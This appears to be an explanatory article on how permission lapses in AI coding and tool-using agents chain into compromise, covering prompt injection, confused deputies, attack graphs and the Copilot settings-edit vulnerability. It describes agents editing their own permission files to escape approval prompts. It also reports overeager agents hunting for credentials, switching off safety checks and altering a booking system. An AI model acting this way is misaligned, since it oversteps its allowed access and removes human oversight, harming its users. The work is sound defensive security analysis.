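# How small permission lapses in AI agents chain into full system compromise

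## What an AI agent is permitted to do and how lapses arise

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file editor or a command line, that acts in several steps towards a goal. To write software, triage support tickets or manage calendars, it must be given permissions on real machines. A permission lapse occurs when an agent can do more than its task needs or its operator intended. Most lapses look minor, such as when an assistant that should only read a folder can also save files there, but they become serious when combined. An escalation chain is a sequence of steps in which each small ability makes the next one possible, until the agent, or someone steering it, controls a whole system.

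In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and found 15 security issues, mostly loose policies and programming errors. By combining these issues, the team ran arbitrary commands through five of the agents and extracted data from anywhere on the user's machine through four, all without the user's approval. In 2026, a chain of lapses at OpenAI began with package downloads and ended in control of a research cluster.

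### How text becomes action

A language model produces only text, so the software around it carries out its actions. The software gives the model descriptions of the available tools, and the model outputs a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The software then runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), summarizes the cycle as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state, repeated until the agent meets the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. A coding agent told to repair a failing test might read the test, edit the program, run the test, read the new error and edit again, so a one-sentence instruction can lead to dozens of tool calls.

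A request from the model does not by itself authorize an action. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write that "the model proposes", and the system around it must still establish on whose behalf the request is made and decide whether to allow it. Dehghantanha says defenders should treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and check its output before anything runs.

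What a tool call can do depends on whose rights it carries. An agent on a programmer's laptop commonly runs under the programmer's own account and can open any file the programmer can, including personal ones such as tax returns. A company may instead set up a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The agent then has the same rights whether an intern or the finance director is using it. Several agents may also share one fixed key. Surapani and colleagues point out that anyone who holds such a key can use it, because the service that receives it cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief with a copy. Delegated tokens, with which a user lends an agent some of their own rights, are tighter but still coarse. Permission to send email, for instance, does not limit who the agent writes to or what it writes about.

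Borrowed rights also make it harder to tell who did what. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an imaginary procurement agent with broad access to finance systems and email. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's rights and approves payments, which the logs record as the actions of a trusted agent.

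### The vocabulary of a chain

Most of the terms for the parts of a chain come from ordinary computer security and predate agents.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | One limited ability gained from a lapse, such as writing a file or reading a credential | A visitor finds that the meeting-room computer can also save to the company's shared drive |
| Credential | A password, token or key that a system accepts as proof of identity | The password to a mailbox |
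| Code execution | The ability to run commands of one's choice on a machine | Sitting down at an unlocked computer and starting any program |
| Persistence | Access that survives the end of a session, a restart or a first clean-up | A former flatmate's fingerprint still unlocks the shared tablet |
| Privilege escalation | Moving from a less powerful account or process to a more powerful one | A child's account on the family computer acquires the parents' administrator rights |
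| Lateral movement | Using access to one machine or service to reach another | Someone inside a mailbox uses it to get into the owner's shopping account |
| Sandbox | An environment meant to confine what a program can read, change and contact | A web page that cannot open the files on the reader's disk |
| Host program | Software outside the sandbox that runs with more rights than the agent | The desktop application in which a confined agent runs |

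Dehghantanha sorts attackers' goals into outcomes, such as data theft or fraud, and enablers, which give the attacker more leverage for later steps. Privilege escalation and persistence are enablers. They may not harm the victim immediately, so they are easy to underrate when each step is assessed separately.

### Why a file write can be more than a file write

An agent that can write files can influence other programs even without permission to run anything, because computers run some files automatically and programs read others as settings. The affected program may have more rights than the agent. The effect can come hours after the write and under a different account, so the write looks like an ordinary edit when checked on its own.

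This category also includes files specific to agents. Many coding agents load standing instructions from text files in the project, and some keep a memory between sessions, so an agent may treat text written in one session as guidance in a later one. Dehghantanha therefore lists file writes among the possible footholds for persistence.

One remedy is to judge a file write together with the actions that follow it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the script's contents, even if the command that starts it looks harmless. This rule is harder to apply when a different program uses the file later.

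### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the classic account of a program misusing its permissions, also involves a file write. It recalls an event about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, let users name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write in its own home directory, which held both its usage statistics and the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

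Every part had worked as designed. Hardy notes that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the extra permission. The compiler was a deputy with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and it had no way to specify which one it was using for each write. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not have directed it to the billing file because the user had no capability for that file.

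A confused deputy is a program that uses its own access rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this formally for agents. Let R be the set of permitted (subject, resource) pairs. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target for which (user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent answers from the personnel database, which it may open for administrative work but the employee may not.

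*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any agent whose legitimate authority an attacker turns to the attacker's own ends through planted text: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The two definitions call for different defences. A system can catch the salary request by comparing it with the user's rights. But if a stranger's email causes an agent to forward its user's own documents, the same comparison finds nothing wrong, because the user has every right to them. To catch this case, the system has to track where the instruction came from.

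### Three sources of a chain

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that the agent treats as instructions. It lets an outsider steer an agent without logging in to it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it by marking user input as data that the database engine can never interpret as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which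 the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

Recent test results look better than that advice might suggest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of its Codex agent. However, the testers used a fixed set of attacks that they had tuned on an older model. David C's point is about guarantees, which these results don't provide, since an attacker who adapts to the target needs to succeed only once.

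An agent can also start a chain without an attacker, by overreaching to finish its task. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a job and, without asking, began searching the machine for other credentials. Another agent failed a safety check before a software release and tried again with the check switched off. Anthropic calls both agents overeager, meaning that they pursued the user's goal but went beyond what the user would approve. On 11 August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report of an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

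Anthropic distinguishes overeagerness from honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy, and from misalignment, in which a model pursues a goal of its own. The company said in March 2026 that it did not then see such misalignment in practice. Unlike prompt injection, none of these involves malicious text that a defender could filter out, and the agent's steps look like competent troubleshooting. Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. The sample is small, but the error is plausible because people are vague about what they have agreed to.

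The remaining source is misconfiguration, where an operator grants more than the job requires. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls this excessive agency. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) divides the problem into too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. For example, a tool meant to read a database connects with an account that can also change and delete records, or a tool meant to fetch one user's documents logs in with an account that can open everyone's. Excessive agency ranked sixth in the 2025 list and, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, ranks third in the 2026 one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that a system which checks rights only at start-up will keep acting on an "allow" decision after it is out of date.

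Users also misconfigure their agents, mostly to avoid interruptions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed whole programming-language interpreters, which is nearly as permissive. Users who keep the prompts approve 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt with one for a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers might have taken more care with their own projects. Even so, human approval seems to be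 a weak barrier against a chain of lapses.

Misconfiguration tends to leave an agent with excess access that makes lapses from the other sources possible. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a software-update agent broad write access across the file system. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and also tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The same request would have failed if the operator had limited the agent's write access to what patching needs.

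### Least privilege and where it runs out

That limit is an instance of least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the rights its task requires. The rule long predates agents. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a paper on confused deputies in agent frameworks, cites a standard source for it, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 article on protecting information in computer systems. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises email and follows an injected message telling it to search the inbox and forward what it finds. A tool with no sending function, a read-only token for the mailbox, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each stop the theft. OWASP also recommends that the mail server and the database enforce such limits themselves, so that the limits don't depend on the model's judgement.

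David C passes on a stricter version from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have a stranger's rights. This deals cleanly with injection but makes the agent less useful, because many people want an agent to read incoming mail and act on it. It does little about overreach, where the instructions come from the rightful user.

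Applying least privilege also requires knowing in advance what a task needs. That is realistic for a payroll program but may not be for an agent that chooses its own steps. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, asks industry how to set least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". NIST has since published a summary of the replies and, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* project page, is still collecting comments. One possible answer is to grant rights just in time. The agent starts with almost none, and the system issues a narrow, short-lived credential for each action after checking the action against the user's request. Surapani and colleagues favour this approach but concede that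 there is no widely adopted vocabulary for stating what a person has approved in a form the receiving service can enforce.

They also identify a harder gap, which they call aggregation. An agent may have good reason to read private documents and to send messages, and each permission passes review, but together they are enough to leak the documents. Applying least privilege to one permission at a time misses this combination. Attack graphs, which model how separate conditions and steps join into a path to harm, are meant to find such combinations before an attacker or an overeager agent does.

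## How attack graphs model a chain of small steps

Security researchers developed attack graphs for computer networks years before anyone gave a language model access to a command line. An analyst describes each machine and each possible step separately, and software works out which sequences of steps lead from an attacker's initial access to a harmful outcome. The graph may show a route to a target, such as the payroll server, that nobody had noticed because each weakness along it seemed too small to fix.

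### From checklists to graphs

In the 1990s an administrator could run a free scanner such as SATAN to check a machine against a list of known weaknesses. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Phillips and Swiler of Sandia National Laboratories objected that such a list gives little idea of how an intruder would use the weaknesses, or whether several of them link into something worse. The fault tree, which safety engineers already used to break a failure down into possible causes, has no loops, so it doesn't suit attacks in which an intruder moves from one machine to two others and then returns to the first with more rights.

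In Phillips and Swiler's graph, each node is a stage of the attack, defined by the machines reached, the attacker's level of access on them and the changes made so far. Each edge is a single action that leads to another stage. The victim takes some of these actions, as when an employee unknowingly runs a planted program.

Software would build the graph from a file describing the network, a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment, and templates for known attack steps. It starts from the attacker's goal, looks for any template that ends there, adds the stage that must come before, and repeats until it reaches something the attacker already has. Every route through the finished graph is a possible attack, even if nobody has carried out those steps in that order.

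Each edge also has a weight, for instance the probability that the step succeeds. If the steps are independent, the probability of completing a route is the product of the probabilities along it. Taking the negative logarithm of each probability turns the product into a sum, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find the most likely attack. Phillips and Swiler expected the probabilities to be rough, since they would come from expert polls, attack statistics and experiments, so they advised looking at all the near-best paths. They had not yet built a graph of realistic size.

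### Why the first graphs grew too large

Sheyner and colleagues, in a 2002 paper reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004), built attack graphs by model checking, a technique engineers use to verify chips and communication protocols. A model checker takes a formal description of a system and a rule that should always hold, and searches for a sequence of events that breaks the rule. Sheyner's team used the rule that an intruder never gains administrator rights on a particular machine. Model checkers normally stop at one counterexample, but the team modified theirs to return all of them, and together these form the attack graph. The team proved that the graph contains every attack possible in the model and no irrelevant states.

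One tool took about five seconds to build an attack graph for a test network with two target machines and four kinds of attack step. When its developers added two machines and four more kinds of step, the run took two hours, mostly in their own graph-building code. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tried the same tool on ten machines with five weaknesses each. It ran for about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges.

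The graphs grew so fast because each node described the state of the whole network at one moment. If an attacker can take ten unrelated steps in any order, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of steps done and not done. There are also more than 3.6 million orders in which to do all ten, though nearly all of them amount to the same attack for a defender.

Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik removed the duplication in 2002 by assuming monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses access already gained and no step spoils the conditions for another. The order of unrelated steps then no longer matters, so the program can keep one list of what the attacker can do. It applies every step whose conditions are on the list, adds the results, and repeats until a pass adds nothing. The list can't hold more abilities than the model contains, so the process ends in a manageable time. Ou and colleagues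 estimated that this method's running time grows as N⁶ at worst for N machines, which they called a very conservative estimate. In tests, their version's running time grew between N² and N³, and it handled 1,000 machines on an ordinary computer of the time.

In *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, Lippmann and Ingols (2005) note that assuming monotonicity excludes attacks that crash a service. The 2002 method also cannot represent an intruder who takes over a firewall and changes its rules, because it works out in advance which machines can reach which. Ou and colleagues reply that nearly all attacks stem from how the system is configured, so an analyst can treat them as monotonic by ignoring low-level detail.

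AI agents lose access when sessions end, short-lived credentials expire or users withdraw permissions. A graph that ignores this exaggerates the danger, but defenders can usually tolerate that error. The firewall problem is more serious because some agents can edit the settings that limit them.

### Facts, rules and two kinds of node

Researchers in several fields use MulVAL, a program that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, wrote at Princeton University. Its input is a set of facts, such as "this server runs this program", "this program has this known flaw" and "the firewall lets traffic through to this server". Scanners collect many of the facts automatically. To these MulVAL applies a set of rules, 24 in the original version, each of the form

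L₀ :- L₁, …, Lₙ

which means that if every statement on the right is true, the one on the left is true as well. The rules describe general techniques and not particular flaws, so they rarely need changing when somebody reports a new flaw.

One of the 24 covers the file writes that the previous section described. In simplified notation, it reads:

`can_run_code_as(attacker, owner) :- can_write(attacker, file), owns(owner, file), malicious(attacker)`

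Two of the rules need no software bug. Under the first, an attacker who can change a user's files gains that user's rights, because the attacker can alter a program that the user later runs. Conversely, under the second, an attacker who can run code as a user can also open that user's files.

The resulting graph has two kinds of node. A derivation node is one application of a rule and needs all its conditions, so it is an AND. A fact node, such as "the attacker can write to the file server", holds if any one derivation leads to it, so it is an OR. In the 2006 paper's example, an outsider takes over a web server and uses it to alter programs on a file server, which can be done in two ways. The outsider then waits for someone to run one of the altered programs at a workstation that has no flaw listed in the model.

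Ou and colleagues say that earlier graphs showed "how the attack can happen", while theirs shows "why". Knowing why is more useful to a defender, because somebody can change the conditions that make the attack possible. When the team ran MulVAL on a real network with hundreds of users, they found a policy violation caused by software flaws, and the administrators acted on it.

### A worked example

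Suppose an agent browses the web for its user and can save files on the user's computer. In the harmful end state, an attacker obtains a credential stored on that computer. The figures in this example are invented.

1. The agent reads hostile text and acts on it (0.3).
2. The agent writes a file to location A (0.5) or to location B (0.4). Either will do.
3. A host program, outside the agent's sandbox, runs the file (0.9).
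4. The credential is readable to that program (0.6).

The four numbered steps form an AND, and the second contains an OR. If the two writes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.113.

| Change by the defender | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.113 |
| Close the less likely write (B) | 0.081 |
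| Close the likelier write (A) | 0.065 |
| Halve the chance that the agent obeys hostile text | 0.057 |
| Close both writes | 0 |
| Stop the host program from running files the agent wrote | 0 |
| Remove the credential from the machine | 0 |

Blocking the more likely of the two writes removes only 43% of the risk, because the agent can still make the other one. Removing the credential reduces the risk of this end state to zero, but the attacker would still have a 0.189 chance of running code through the host program and might find something else worth taking.

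Multiplying the steps' success probabilities gives the exact chance that the whole chain succeeds if each probability is conditional, meaning that testers measured it in cases where the earlier steps had succeeded. If they measured each step on its own, the product is right only when the steps are independent, which Lippmann and Ingols call an "unlikely assumption". An attacker who gets into one user's account, for example, is much more likely to get into a second. Phillips and Swiler had already noted this case and recommended treating the two break-ins as a single event.

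The two writes in the example may be linked in the same way. If one sandbox setting governs both locations, B might succeed only when A does. The chance of at least one write would then fall from 0.7 to 0.5, and the chance of the whole chain succeeding would fall to 0.081. Links between steps can also raise the chain's probability. For example, a carelessly configured machine is more likely to have both a host program that runs unchecked files and a credential left in the open. If nobody knows how the steps are related, the chain's probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. It would be 0.3 if every other step the attacker needs succeeded whenever the agent obeyed the text. These figures are for a single attempt, and an attacker who can retry will have a higher chance of success.

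### Choosing what to cut

A cut set is a set of conditions whose removal blocks every path to the end state. In the example, each of three conditions is a cut set by itself: the agent obeys hostile text, the host program runs the file, and the credential is readable. The two writes together form another. That pair is minimal, because an attacker can still reach the credential if either write stays open, but it is not the smallest cut set, because each of the others needs only one fix.

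An analyst can easily check whether a proposed set of fixes is enough by deleting the steps they prevent and seeing whether the attacker can still reach the goal. Sheyner's team proved that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* shows that this problem is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem. Each attack path is treated as a set of steps, and the task is to choose the fewest steps that include at least one from every path.

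In practice, analysts accept an approximate answer. A greedy method picks the step whose removal breaks the most remaining paths, discards those paths and repeats. The resulting set may be larger than necessary, but there is a provable limit on how much larger. Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, also approximate, using textbook algorithms for a closely related problem. Phillips and Swiler suggested dividing each defence's benefit by its cost and taking the best ratio first. This suits agents better, because the fix that blocks the most paths may be to stop the agent from writing files, which would defeat the purpose of a coding agent.

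A graph can also show where a partial control would help most. Sheyner's team made up detection rates for their small network and calculated that an intruder had a 0.2 chance of reaching the goal unnoticed. A monitor on the target machine reduced that to 0.16. A monitor on the traffic between the two internal machines reduced it to 0.025, because the intruder's best strategy depended on nobody watching that link.

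For one agent on one laptop, the calculation is trivial. Making sure the graph contains all the paths is harder. Lippmann and Ingols describe a tool from George Mason University which calculated that removing one file-copying program from a web server would protect a machine behind it. They point out that an intruder has many other ways to get a file onto a server. The model left out those alternatives, so removing the program was only a partial fix.

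### Extending MulVAL to agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to applications in which several agents work together. It adds facts that record which agent takes the user's request, which produces the final output, what tools each agent has and which agents have contact with the internet. These facts also record which agents pass information to one another and through what kind of memory. Other facts name the language model behind each agent, the known weaknesses of that version and any missing safeguard.

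The new rules connect these facts. Under one, an agent is open to prompt injection if it receives user input, its model version has a recorded weakness of the right kind, and nothing checks the input. Under a second, the problem spreads to the next agent if that agent also has a suitable weakness and can contact the internet.

No standard catalogue of model weaknesses existed, so the team started one. It held 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks. Where possible, a record includes the attack's measured success rate. ATAG uses these rates to score attack paths. It multiplies the scores of conditions that must all hold, and takes the highest score when any one of several conditions is enough.

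The team tested ATAG on two applications, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The first was a trip planner in which one agent identifies the destination, a second researches it and a third writes the itinerary. The attacker adds a recommendation for a particular website to the request. The research agent visits the site, picks up hidden instructions there and passes the result on, and the finished itinerary sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose. The graph represents this as prompt injection in the first agent, excessive agency in the second and misinformation from the third.

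The second application answered email. One agent coordinated others that fetched, sorted, ranked and replied to messages. The attacker's first email got the system to reveal its instructions. A second, disguised as urgent work, led the replying agent to search the mailbox for sensitive messages and send details of them to the attacker. That agent had permission both to search the mailbox and to send replies, which is an example of the aggregation problem from the previous section.

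ATAG's graphs contained every step of both attacks. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a minor lapse, such as an unchecked input, can lead to a serious outcome, and that the links between agents become weak points when nothing checks what passes through them. They also observed that agents connected in sequence fail one after another, and that an attacker can have several goals to pursue in a coordinated group.

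Their claim that the results validate ATAG's accuracy is harder to accept. They designed the attacks, wrote rules describing them and then found the attacks in the graph. This shows that the notation can express such attacks, but not that it would reveal one its users had missed. The email rules also make leaking the system's instructions a precondition for leaking private messages. In the actual attack, the first leak was reconnaissance, which an attacker who guessed how the system worked could presumably skip. A defender who trusted the graph might block the first leak and think the messages were safe, much as the George Mason tool suggested removing one copying program.

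ATAG's scoring also has weaknesses. In the worked example, its rule for alternatives gives the chance of success by the best single route, 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.081. Blocking the less likely write would cut the real risk from 0.113 to 0.081 but leave this score unchanged. Multiplying success rates across agents that all run on the same model is also doubtful, because a trick that works on one will probably work on the next. If a trick has a 0.5 chance of working on each of three agents, multiplication gives a 0.125 chance that it works on all three, but the true chance is 0.5 if it always works on either all of them or none. The case studies did not compare computed scores with how often the full attacks succeeded.

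Gandhi and colleagues left larger systems to future work. ATAG lists every path before ranking them. In 2006, Ou and colleagues reported that listing paths separately caused an exponential blow-up on a real network of only 20 machines.

### Checking the graph while the agent runs

ATAG analyses a system as its designers describe it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which builds a graph of what the agents are actually doing and checks it during the task.

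They define privilege escalation more broadly than usual. For a user's request q, let T_q be the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil it, including the details of each action. An agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action outside T_q, and a message to another agent counts as an action. T_q is generally unknown in advance, and NIST's draft raised the same problem about least privilege.

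SEAgent therefore relies on policies. Before deployment, someone labels every agent, tool and database with security attributes. During a task, SEAgent records how information flows between them, across several rounds of conversation if necessary. When an agent tries to use a tool, SEAgent checks the path that led to that action against its policies, then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. This lets a policy permit two actions separately but forbid a particular path that joins them.

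Ji and colleagues show why this is needed with an agent that runs a house. The agent takes requests from the owner and guests, but guests are not allowed to open the front door. When the researchers combined a harmless request from the owner with hostile text from a guest, the agent was likely to open the door, even though its model had been specially trained to resist injection. A policy that forbids any path from a guest's message to the door lock does not depend on the model detecting the injection.

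SEAgent blocked every attack in tests on two collections of attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The attacks included injected text, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and confused deputies. SEAgent also completed about as many ordinary tasks as an agent with no protection. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart, lost up to 34% of task success and wrongly blocked up to 20% of legitimate actions on tasks with several tools.

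The perfect score depends on the labels and policies being right for the system, and someone has to write them for each new system. Ji and colleagues also assume that the tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their rights only when outside text prompts them to. The second assumption leaves out the overeager agents described in the previous section, even though their actions fit the paper's definition of escalation. A policy would block a forbidden path whatever the agent's reason for taking it, but the tests did not measure how often overeager agents cause harm along permitted paths.

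This kind of monitor also has difficulty with files that an agent writes and other programs later use. SEAgent monitors agents and their tools, so it can detect an agent saving a file. If a separate program runs that file an hour later, no agent has called a tool and there may be nothing to check. The policy would have to block the write itself, and its author would need to know which files other programs run.

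### Can a model's behaviour be a fact?

One objection to attack graphs for agents is that they shouldn't treat "this agent is vulnerable to injection" as the same kind of fact as "this port is open". The objection hardly arose for servers, because a scanner can find out whether a server runs a particular version of a program. Whether a model follows a planted instruction depends on the wording, on what else the model has read and partly on chance. The provider may also replace the model next month.

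ATAG attaches a probability to each combination of attack and model version. This accounts for chance in whether an attack succeeds, but the catalogue held barely more than one record per model version. The probabilities also do little to account for an attacker who changes tactics. An analyst who entered the Claude models' clean result in the Trajectory Labs tests as a probability of zero would remove the whole chain from the graph, including the unsafe host program and the exposed credential.

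A more cautious reply is to assume that the model will fail. Lippmann and Ingols recommended assuming worst-case values for unknown details of ordinary attacks, then examining more closely the few weaknesses that turn out to matter. David C gives designers similar advice about injection. In the worked example, setting the probability of the first step to 1 raises the probability of the whole chain from 0.113 to 0.378. The other fixes keep the same relative value, since closing the likelier write still removes 43% of the risk and removing the credential still removes all of it. The objection therefore affects the final number more than the choice of what to fix.

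The worst case does not account for differences between models, though a model that ignores 99 injections in 100 is safer than one that ignores half. An analyst can use the measured rate at which a model follows injections to estimate how often attacks will succeed, and the worst case to decide where to put controls.

Attack graphs have also always included people, whose behaviour is unpredictable. Phillips and Swiler drew edges for a victim who runs a planted program. MulVAL's rule about file writes is based on the assumption that the owner will eventually run the altered file. The graphs were useful even though nobody can scan for such behaviour.

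Overeager agents are harder to model, because analysts write rules for known attack techniques and an agent trying to finish a job may do something else. Dropping the `malicious` condition from MulVAL's rules partly addresses this. The graph then shows what the agent could reach for any reason, and a readable credential counts as usable whether the agent looks for it because of a stranger or a login error. Another rule should treat an agent that can write to its own permissions file as holding every permission the file can grant. In 2025, researchers found several coding assistants that could write to their own permissions files.

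## Coding assistants that could edit their own settings

GitHub Copilot is the best documented of these assistants, and its flaw makes the simplest chain. Copilot is a coding agent that works inside editors such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code). *GitHub Copilot*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, describes the flaw. In mid-2025 Copilot normally asked before it ran a command, but it could create and change files in the project folder without asking. VS Code read some of its settings from that folder, including one that controlled whether Copilot had to ask.

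An attacker plants text where Copilot will read it, such as in a source file, web page or bug report. The text gets Copilot to change the project's settings so it no longer has to ask before acting. Copilot can then run any command with the developer's rights. Rehberger's first demonstration only opened the calculator, a customary harmless proof that the attack worked, but a later one downloaded malware and put the machine under the control of a remote server. The chain worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. Rehberger also tried hiding the text in characters that don't show on screen, but this was much less reliable because models often refused such text and VS Code usually flagged it.

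A developer watching the screen had little chance to step in. VS Code shows buttons to keep or undo each of Copilot's edits, but the file on disk has already changed by then, so "keep" does nothing. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that this was deliberate, since the agent makes its changes step by step across several files. A GitHub researcher found a related route through a settings file outside the project, and the calculator opened before the researcher could review the edit.

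### The one edge to cut

The attacker needs every condition in this chain, so in an attack graph they form an AND.

| Condition | What it gives the agent, or whoever steers it | Control that would stop the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot reads hostile text and follows it | A new goal | Keeping untrusted text away from the agent |
| Copilot may write project files without asking | A file-write primitive | Approval before every write |
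| One of those files holds Copilot's permissions | The power to write its own policy | Putting that file out of the agent's reach |
| VS Code applies the changed settings at once | Freedom from approval prompts | Having the user confirm any loosening of permissions |
| Copilot has a tool for running commands | Code execution as the developer | A sandbox, which would limit the damage more than prevent it |

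An agent's policy here means the rules that decide what it may do without asking. The third row corresponds to the rule, mentioned at the end of the previous section, about an agent that can write to its own permissions file. In MulVAL's notation it could read:

`has_permission(agent, P) :- can_write(agent, policy), can_grant(policy, P)`

Once this rule applies, the other permissions in the graph no longer limit the agent. An analyst may have correctly recorded that Copilot cannot run commands without approval, but Copilot can edit its own settings to remove that requirement.

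Removing any one of the conditions would break the chain, but most are hard or impossible to remove. Developers use a coding agent because it writes files and runs commands. It also has to read material from strangers, and no model follows only the right instructions every time. GitHub's researcher found in 2025 that tool outputs could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist, but the researcher could still trick it reliably.

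The remaining link is the one that lets Copilot use its permission to write project files to change its own policy. Without that link, an attacker who has fooled the model can still damage the project's files, but the next command brings up an approval prompt. The developer loses only the agent's ability to change a handful of files unattended.

### Severity and repair

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it and replied a few weeks later that it was already tracking the problem. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had reported it too, and Ari Marzuk seems to have found it in parallel. Microsoft released its fix on 12 August.

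The CVE Program's public catalogue of software flaws lists this one as CVE-2025-53773. In its entry, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10 (High). The US cybersecurity agency CISA added that it knew of no exploitation and rated the technical impact "total". On its own scale, Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" and exploitation "less likely", according to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025).

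In the catalogue entry, Microsoft listed only Visual Studio 2022 before version 17.14.12 as affected. Rehberger had demonstrated the chain in VS Code, which is a separate program. An administrator searching the catalogue by product would not have learned from this entry that VS Code was affected.

It is also unclear when VS Code users were fully protected. In its account, which GitHub Security Lab (2025) announced on 25 August, GitHub wrote that the agent could no longer edit files outside the project. But it described compulsory confirmation for edits to configuration files as "coming soon" and available only in a preview version. Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the notes for a release on 11 September, lists this confirmation as a new feature. By default, it covers system folders, files outside the project and "dotfiles", which have names starting with a dot and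 often store programs' settings.

The same release made it harder to turn off all approval prompts. The developers had seen users do so "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences", some because they wrongly believed another feature required it. VS Code now displayed a warning the first time a user turned the prompts off. The developers also renamed the setting without carrying over old choices, so users who wanted no prompts had to turn them off again.

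The new check soon proved to have flaws too. On 11 November 2025 Microsoft disclosed one in the Copilot extension, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62449* (2025) lists at 6.8, or Medium. According to Microsoft's description, reproduced by CIRCL, an attacker could use it to get past VS Code's protection for sensitive files. The flaw was a path traversal, in which a program misjudges where a file is because of how its path is written. GCVE carries Microsoft's description of a second flaw with the same effect, caused by poor checking of the model's output. Both flaws are less serious than the original, since an attacker would still have to get the model to follow hostile text. They show that a rule against writing to the policy file works only if the program can recognise that file.

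### The same flaw in Roo Code

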